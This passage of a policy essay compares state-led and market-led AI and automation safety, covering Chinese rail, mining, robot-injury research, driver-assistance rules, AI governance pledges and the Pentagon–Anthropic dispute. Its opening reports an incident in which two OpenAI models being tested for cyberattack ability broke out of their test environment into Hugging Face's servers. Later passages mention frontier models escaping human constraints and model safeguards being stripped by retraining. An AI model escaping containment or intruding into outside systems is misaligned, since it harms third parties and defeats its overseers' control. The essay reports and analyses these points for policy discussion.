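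Defenders of state-led deployment reply that the same government can impose a safety standard within months and does not have to protect anyone's profits. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, instead criticizes the United States, arguing that its market-led policy pays too little attention to safety. Zhong cites an incident in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. No state deadline was involved, so commercial labs can evidently fail in this way without one. But Zhong names no Chinese rule that would have prevented the incident.

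### High-speed rail

China's Ministry of Railways planned, built and ran the country's high-speed rail network while also regulating its safety. It hurried to open the line from Beijing to Shanghai, which began service on June 30, 2011, the day before the Communist Party's 90th anniversary and about a year ahead of the original schedule.

On July 23, lightning damaged signaling equipment on another line, near Wenzhou. The equipment wrongly showed an occupied stretch of track as clear, and one train ran into the back of another. Forty people died and 172 were injured. The State Council named a senior railway official as one of the investigation's leaders, then replaced him after public criticism.

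In December 2011, the investigators reported serious design flaws in the signaling equipment, which a state-owned company had developed, and concluded that the ministry had put it into use without proper checks. They also blamed railway staff for mishandling the failure and held 54 people responsible. These findings support the first three claims. The fourth claim fits the crash less well, because passengers and bloggers spread the news so widely that officials could not contain it.

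The government responded quickly. In August 2011, it cut top speeds from 350 to 300 kilometers an hour on the fastest lines and from 250 to 200 on the next tier, and it suspended approval of new lines. The speed cuts did not address the cause, since the moving train was traveling at only about 99 kilometers an hour when it hit the other. The more relevant reform came in 2013, when the government abolished the railway ministry and moved train operations to a state company and safety regulation to a separate agency.

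Some of China's high-speed trains returned to 350 kilometers an hour in 2017. The network grew from about 6,600 kilometers in 2011 to about 48,000 in 2024 without another collision on the scale of the one that killed 40 people in 2011, although a derailment in Guizhou killed a driver in 2022. State-led building on a tight schedule can therefore become safe, but in this case it took a fatal collision and reforms that included separating the regulator from the operator.

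### Machines in dangerous work

Automation targets can also serve safety directly. In 2015, the State Administration of Work Safety began a campaign to replace people with machines in mines, chemical plants and other dangerous workplaces. It aimed to cut the number of workers in high-risk positions by at least 30% by mid-2018. Unlike a robot density target, this one was based on how many people were removed from dangerous work.

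Official figures show 6,995 deaths in Chinese coal mines in 2002, 598 in 2015 and 333 in 2018. About 96% of that decline came before the campaign started, so the campaign cannot explain most of it, though it may have helped afterward. Earlier causes included the closure of thousands of small mines, the mechanization of larger ones and a mine safety inspectorate the government created around 2000.

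Pressure to produce can reverse some of these gains. After a power shortage in 2021, Beijing told mines to dig more coal. In 2022, output rose by about a tenth and deaths rose from 178 to 245, so deaths per ton rose by more than a fifth. One year is weak evidence, because a single large accident can move the total. But the increase fits the worry better than the reply, since the same government was demanding both coal and safety. Mine owners have also hidden deaths, so the true numbers are probably higher.

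### Do robots make factories safer?

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robots as Guardians* that industrial robots are a major reason Chinese workplaces became safer between 2013 and 2019. They measure each city's exposure to robots from its original mix of industries, much as Giuntella and colleagues did when studying jobs, and compare changes in accidents between more and less exposed cities.

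They find that one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with about 0.25 fewer severe accidents and 0.035 fewer deaths per 1,000 people. They calculate that robots account for about two-thirds of the fall in accidents over the period and more than 70% of the fall in deaths. These shares imply that exposure rose by a little under half a robot per 1,000 workers. The estimate can only describe changes of about that size, because a full extra robot would imply a drop in accidents larger than the average city's entire 2013 rate of 0.218 per 1,000 people.

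The effect on deaths also looks too large. In a city of a million people, half of whom work, one more robot per 1,000 workers means 500 robots. The estimate associates that increase with 35 fewer deaths a year, or one for every 14 robots. If each robot replaced 3.6 workers, those workers would have faced a 2% chance of dying each year. That is more than ten times the risk in Chinese coal mines in 2002, assuming about five million miners. Robots may also protect the people who keep working beside them, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

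A change in the official statistics may explain the problem. The 2013 death rate in the study, 0.0446 per 1,000 people, amounts to about 61,000 deaths across China. The national total for work-safety accidents was that high because it included road deaths, which factory robots can do little to prevent. In 2016, the government stopped counting accidents unrelated to business, and the total fell from 66,182 to 43,062 in one year. If the cities' figures changed in the same way, much of the decline that Luo and colleagues credit to robots came from the new definition. Comparing cities removes any part of that change that affected them all equally, so robots may still have had an effect, but it is doubtful how much of the decline they caused.

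Because officials have reasons to manipulate accident reports, Luo and colleagues check the result against two other sources. In a household survey, injuries fell more in cities with greater robot exposure, especially among older and less educated workers and those in physically demanding factory jobs. Senior professionals and service workers saw little change. This pattern fits robots taking over dangerous tasks better than it fits growing wealth or stricter inspections across a whole city. Web searches about compensation for workplace injuries also suggest that injuries fell more where robot exposure was greater.

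The survey also suggests that jobs themselves became safer, since little of the improvement came from people moving to safer occupations or out of work. Robots therefore probably reduce injuries, though nobody has measured well by how much. Ma's estimates of how robot subsidies affect welfare leave out this benefit. It would justify subsidizing robots that take over hazardous tasks, but the conditions Ma found in city programs mostly concern where the robot comes from and how large the buyer is.

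### Driver assistance after the Xiaomi crash

China's rules for cars are the best recent test of whether the state can quickly impose standards on an industry it promotes. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to Xiaomi, the driver-assistance system was steering the car at 116 kilometers an hour when it detected an obstacle and issued a warning. The driver took over, and the car hit a concrete barrier seconds later.

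The response came in steps:

| Date | What the regulators did |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | MIIT told carmakers not to exaggerate in advertisements or test unfinished features on customers |
| September 2025 | MIIT published a draft binding standard for driver assistance, planned to apply from 2027 |
| September 2025 | The market regulator announced a recall of about 117,000 SU7s, which Xiaomi would fix with a software update |
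| December 2025 | MIIT approved the first two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions |
| February 2026 | MIIT issued a binding standard that requires car doors to have mechanical releases, starting in 2027 |

The draft standard for driver assistance came less than six months after the crash. The recall affected one of China's best-known companies. The door rule followed another fatal SU7 crash, in which rescuers could not open the doors, and it forces many carmakers to redesign their cars. These actions support the reply that the state can act quickly and need not protect profits.

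The case also shows that a regulator that promotes its own industry may act late. Carmakers had been selling these systems as "smart driving" for years, but MIIT, which both promotes the car industry and decides which models can go on sale, firmly restrained the systems only after people had died. It had tightened its control of software updates a month before the crash, so it was not ignoring the risk. The Xiaomi deaths were front-page news, whereas an accident involving a robot in a supplier's factory would attract far less attention and put less pressure on officials to respond.

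### Rules for humanoids and AI agents

Chinese law distinguishes between mandatory national standards, which products must meet before sale, and recommended standards, which companies may ignore unless a law or contract refers to them. The rules for humanoid robots are mostly recommended standards. In February 2026, a standards committee under MIIT published a six-part framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI, including one part on safety and ethics. It lists the standards the industry needs, many of which will take years to draft. The committee's deputy heads include founders of the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot. Manufacturers help write technical standards in most countries, but in China the state is also putting their robots into factories.

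Humanoids need new safety rules because existing ones assume that a robot stays upright when it stops. The usual way to make an industrial robot safe in an emergency is to cut its power, but a humanoid that loses power falls over and could land on the person who pressed the stop button. The International Organization for Standardization is working on a standard for robots that must balance, but the 2026 humanoid campaign went ahead before it was finished and let workplace owners run the safety tests themselves. Yu (2026), in *China's humanoid boom hits its next bottleneck*, says the industry's next problem is making the robots measurable, interoperable and safe.

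The documents behind AI Plus give officials numerical targets for deploying AI agents by 2027 but none for safety. The State Council sets targets for AI penetration. It also calls for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, but gives no numbers or dates for them. MIIT and its partner agencies set a numerical target for industrial agents, but on safety they promise only to classify agents by risk and to "explore" ways to register them and control what they can access.

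China has binding rules for AI, but most of them concern what the public sees. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to meet security requirements, and many must pass an assessment and register their models with the Cyberspace Administration. The assessments focus on illegal and politically sensitive content, along with discrimination and privacy. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, a rule that took effect within days of the AI Plus launch, according to IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law*. The 2023 rules exempt companies that use AI only internally, so they don't cover an agent that controls a cement kiln, which is the kind of agent AI Plus promotes. General workplace safety law still applies to it.

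| Rule | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Content and data in public services |
| Content labels, 2025 | Binding | Identifying AI-generated material |
| Door releases, 2026 | Binding from 2027 | Product safety |
| Driver assistance, draft of 2025 | Planned to bind from 2027 | Product safety |
| Humanoid standards framework, 2026 | Voluntary | Product safety and compatibility |
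| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Voluntary | All AI risks, including loss of control |
| Life-cycle safety standards | Promised in November 2026 | Not yet published |

### Control of advanced AI

Product safety, which concerns whether a machine injures people nearby or fails at its job, is a different problem from control of advanced AI, which concerns whether people can still direct or stop a system capable enough to evade them. Rail and driver assistance suggest that the Chinese government handles product safety by letting a technology spread and tightening the rules after a visible failure. That can work when each failure is limited, but it is a poor way to manage a system whose first serious failure might be impossible to undo.

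Chinese officials have begun to discuss this danger openly, though none of the documents cited here binds companies. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, covers loss of human control and the use of AI to make weapons. In January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published guidance for industry, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), arguing that development will last only if safety is part of it. MIRI, an American institute that favors international limits on AI, collected official statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which quotes Xi Jinping calling in July for measures "to forestall loss of control".

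The strongest warning came in November 2026, in Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals humans did not intend, which could threaten human survival. The essay signals what officials may safely say and probably what leaders are considering, but it is not a rule.

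The essay's remedies are much milder than its diagnosis. In *Qiushi*'s summary, it calls for "red lines" that nobody may cross, without naming any, and for room for companies to experiment. It recommends that countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, to build trust before turning to harder ones. That may be realistic diplomacy, since the essay also says that a single global technical standard can take years to negotiate, but it leaves the most dangerous systems for last.

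The planning agency's pledge of November 3, 2026 is closer to becoming law. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of one of its departments, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a report by the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Developers and operators would have to manage risks more strictly and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities. To reduce the burden on the industry, Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under relaxed rules.

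There are reasons to doubt the pledge. The agency had already promised in July to speed up an AI law, Sina reported, and the State Council had put one on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024, but Caixin noted in November that China still had no unified national AI law. The agency also coordinates AI Plus, so the standards will come from the part of the government responsible for rapid deployment. A rule that lets another body delay a model's release would be a better sign of independence.

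### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States has a more limited form of the same conflict, because its government buys AI for the military and can punish suppliers in the name of national security. In fall 2025, a dispute began when the Pentagon asked the AI company Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

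According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials in January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. In February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. Otherwise, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its usage limits. The two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in early March.

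Two courts have reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing the continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

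Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, arguing that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves the right to refuse lawful orders when missions depend on its systems. A democratic version of the argument is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight. Lin's order weakens the practical argument, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or switch it off, and its limits existed only in the contract. Two of the judges at the appeals hearing also pointed to the unpredictability of AI models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry applies equally to the suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms, and it is also a reason to limit what the models may do.

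On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

The dispute involved only a private safety standard, not a public one, but it shows how a state can weaken safety limits simply as a buyer. The "any lawful use" clause works as a standard for the whole market, since every supplier that wants the Pentagon's business must give up limits stricter than the law. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the company told the court it might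 lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in canceled contracts. Other companies will have noticed that risk. The argument that a state need not protect profits is less reassuring here, because the same freedom let officials threaten a company's business for keeping a safety limit.

Unlike in most Chinese cases, the company in the American case could sue, criticize the government in the press and keep selling to everyone else. These checks did not stop the designation, and a final ruling may take years, but they forced the government to defend its reasons in public. Chinese agencies seldom have to do this when they overrule a company.

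### How standards travel with exports

Chinese machines sold abroad mostly have to meet the rules of the buyer's country. From January 2027, a humanoid sold in the European Union will have to comply with a new machinery regulation, whatever subsidies its maker received. MIIT and its partners encourage companies to meet foreign rules, and their AI plan for manufacturing offers help with certification abroad. Subsidized exports therefore need not lower safety in countries with strict rules and inspectors to enforce them.

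Countries without safety rules of their own will get whatever manufacturers build for their home market, so strict Chinese standards would protect foreign buyers too. A carmaker that must fit mechanical door releases in China will probably fit them to its export models, because two designs cost more than one. Voluntary standards for humanoids don't give buyers in poorer countries that assurance, and Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids.

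Beijing also wants influence over international rules. China leads the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Beijing Review's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Leading usually means drafting the text and steering the experts who negotiate it. Governments can ignore these standards, but many poorer ones adopt international standards because writing their own is expensive. The number of standards does not indicate how strict they are, and many AI standards cover terms, data formats and testing methods rather than limits on what a system may do.

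AI models are harder to regulate at a border than machines. The Phoenix report cites MIT and Hugging Face research showing that Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it on their own computers and often remove its safeguards with a little extra training. China's registration rules apply to a company that offers a chatbot to the public in Shanghai, but not to a firm in Jakarta that downloads the same model and connects it to a power plant.
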